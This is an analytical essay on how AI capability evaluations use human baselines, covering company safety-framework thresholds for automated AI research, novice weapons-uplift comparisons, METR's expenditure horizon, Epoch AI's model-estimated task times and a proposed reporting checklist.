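AI companies publish safety frameworks that define how capable a model must be before they add safeguards or stop. The thresholds in the next table concern AI's ability to do AI research and come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's work.

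| Company | The company's line | Baseline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | High-context: its whole research staff |
| Anthropic (alternative) | AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research | The pace of progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Its own researchers in 2024 |
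| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The best scientists, or the company's pace in 2024 |
| Google, automation | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | High-context: existing teams |
| Google, acceleration | AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | The historical pace |

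OpenAI's phrase "mid-career" describes a person's skill but doesn't specify their context. Comparing with 2024 is also difficult because nobody can rerun that year, and OpenAI's researchers already had some AI tools then. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these definitions may have changed.

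Anthropic's threshold used to refer to an entry-level researcher who works remotely. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate that person's work, and they said no. When it later asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, 4 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. An entry-level researcher starts with little context, so the old threshold was fairly close to METR's new hire. The current threshold refers to the entire research staff, which is much further from anything METR times.

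The usual tests do not match the comparison in these frameworks. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or only the score people reached after 8 or 40 hours. The reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 include tests whose pass marks are based on the average time people take to reach a given score. These tests compare a model with individuals on separate problems, whereas the frameworks refer to whole teams that know their own projects.

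A model that can't match one person's eight hours of work on a well-defined problem is unlikely to replace a team, so failing such a test is informative. Passing shows much less, and the strongest models now pass many of these tests, so companies need evidence about the teams themselves.

Google comes closest to saying it will use such evidence. It may count how much AI has accelerated its own research, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into this than it does. That would be a high-context comparison with its own past, though outsiders would find the evidence hard to check.

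Researchers' productivity and the pace of progress are different measures, even with good internal records. Anthropic reworded its policy in version 3.1 because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either, and the phrase now refers to progress in AI capabilities. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and twice that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

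The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the numbers. METR recounts that Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code from Mythos, while Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at around fourfold. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated in November that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research and development by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. He objects to Anthropic not treating its threshold as met.

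With an estimate of 1.9, whether the pace has doubled depends on the baseline. If the pace without AI was 10% slower than METR assumed, the estimate would be 2.1. Anthropic compares today's pace with two baselines, both without significant help from AI. One is the pace it would have expected, and the other is the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. As AI takes over more of the research, the last period without significant AI help becomes older and harder to compare with the present.

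*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's "Critical" line on similar grounds. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement precisely enough to measure one, and it decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. Its threshold of a fivefold acceleration is also more permissive than Anthropic's twofold threshold. The post instead proposes a limit on METR's time horizon, which an independent body could measure. But the baseline would then be METR's contractors rather than OpenAI's researchers, so the measurement would be further from automated research.

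OpenAI's other milestones have the same ambiguity. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that this includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Well-defined tasks, like METR's self-contained ones, need much less context. The definition also doesn't include a required success rate. A month later, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided.

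OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in its research organization. That ratio measures how much OpenAI uses agents. It has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure how long people would have taken to do the same work.

### How much a model helps an unskilled attacker

For biological and chemical weapons, all three companies are concerned about people who could not cause the harm on their own. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI to "novice" actors with a basic relevant background. Google refers to actors with low to medium resources. The comparison should therefore be between novices with the model and similar novices without it, as in the randomized trials of programmers.

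Many published tests compare a model's answers with experts' scores. If a model beats experts on laboratory questions, it probably has knowledge that novices lack, which is a good reason to run a trial with novices. That result does not show that a novice using the model would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons is even harder to test against people, because perhaps only hundreds of specialists have the relevant expertise.

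The companies also differ on what the people without the model may use. OpenAI allows them the tools available in 2021, and Google allows anything except generative AI. Suppose novices complete a harmless practice task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with last year's model and 30% with this year's. This year's model adds 20 percentage points over 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's model. A company that compared each model only with the previous year's could report a small increase every year while the total increase over 2021 tools became large.

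### Comparing budgets: the expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same gain. Using it avoids timing people on long research problems. If s(x) is the percentage gain an agent achieves by spending x dollars, and c is what people spend on a 1% gain, the horizon is the x at which s(x) = x/c. METR put c at $2,500 on the NanoGPT speedrun. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 was $3,300, which would give both the agent and the people a gain of about 1.3%.

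The estimate of c comes from very little data. Two contributors said that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% together, took 142 hours, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every improvement in the contest. Its total for those six was 37% below the contributors' total. For one improvement, a small patch that followed 40 hours of reading and experiments, it estimated about 7 hours. METR corrected for this difference and arrived at 16 hours per 1%.

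The true cost could easily be higher, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That time adds 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 improvements, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average. Counting such time for everyone would bring c to around $5,000.

The next table gives METR's horizons for different values of c.

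| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A constant error cancels in a doubling time, but not here. When c rises from $1,000 to $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 27 times longer and the two models' ranking reverses. METR expects the relative horizons of different models to hold despite such errors if the models' gains respond to spending in the same way, but these two models' gains evidently do not. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit on each run, so using it seems to assume that further spending would have yielded almost nothing.

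METR gets a high-context baseline without asking anyone to repeat the work. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and comparing only working hours would leave them out. A continuous score gives more information per run than a pass-or-fail result.

The horizon counts every gain in full, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speedup from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The acceptable part amounts to gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people would have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most research teams use agents. It works only while agents' gains level off sooner than people's. If an agent's gains kept pace with people's at every budget, the two curves would never cross, and the horizon would be undefined.

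### Asking a model how long a person would need

Epoch AI estimated a high-context baseline without recruiting anyone. It analyzed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into the public repository for Codex, its coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each would take one experienced engineer working without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It told the models to assume that the engineer already knew the codebase. Collecting a baseline for thousands of real changes by timing people would be too expensive.

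Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work, compared with 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025. (The share in the quarter before that was 2%, but it covers only 101 working days.)

The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the total depends heavily on which model's estimates are used. If all the estimates were half the true times, days estimated at 12 hours or more would really contain at least 24. The share of days with at least 24 hours would then have grown from 7.1% to 25.1%, or about 3.5-fold instead of 12-fold. So even when every estimate is off by the same factor, the error can greatly change the growth in the share of days above a fixed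 cutoff.

Agreement among models also doesn't show that their estimates match people's. In METR's earlier work on this method, models' predictions were within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but those models were given full records of agents' work, while Epoch AI's were given the code changes and their descriptions. The NanoGPT comparison suggests that a model given only the finished code will miss time spent on ideas that failed.

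Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The figures are better evidence of growing output than of how much time the tools save.

### What human baselines cost

Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $160,000 to $480,000 at the $50 to $150 an hour that METR has paid. Because many attempts at long tasks fail, getting two successes per task could take four or more attempts, which would at least double the cost if people worked the full 32 hours before failing.

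The results might go out of date quickly, since the strongest models' time horizons are probably around 32 hours already. High-context baselines are harder to get, even with a large budget, because a project may have only two or three maintainers and they have other work.

A reasonable compromise is to have AI models estimate most task times and to measure a few. If the models rank tasks well but get the scale wrong, timing 20 or 30 randomly chosen tasks would correct most of the error. The timings would also show whether the ranking was any good. METR's comparison on six improvements checked both scale and ranking, and the models' estimates were too low and only weakly related to the contributors' own.

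### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes the most relevant published checklist for human baselines. It calls for details about the participants, the statistics behind the human score, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

The question about differences matters because developers often modify tests. For its report on o3, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in one biology test into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A human score on the multiple-choice version would be too high for a fair comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three company reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently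 and a few were missing from all three.

For technical work, a checklist also has to cover context, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* leaves out. A report should state:

- **How long the baseliners had worked on the project, as well as their general experience.** Without this, readers may take a contractor's two hours for a maintainer's.
- **How the researchers found and paid them.** Otherwise a task may look hard only because people gave up to earn more elsewhere.
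- **How many people tried, how many failed, and how the researchers combined the results.** An average, a best attempt and a pooled score can put the same AI system on opposite sides of the human level.
- **Which human times came from people working and which from a guess by staff or a model.** Readers could otherwise mistake estimates for measurements, especially on long tasks.
- **What the instructions supplied, and what time, tools and references each side had.** This prevents a result on a self-contained task, or against doctors who could not look anything up, from passing as a result about ordinary work.
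- **Who or what judged the work.** Code that passes its tests may still be unusable.
- **The cost of failed runs, experiments and checking.** An agent can look cheap only because someone else pays for these.
- **For claims about help, what people without the model could use.** A baseline that includes last year's model hides the help that people already get from it.
- **How the conclusion changes if the human times are half or twice as long.** A doubling time will usually survive this, but a claim that AI has passed human experts may not.
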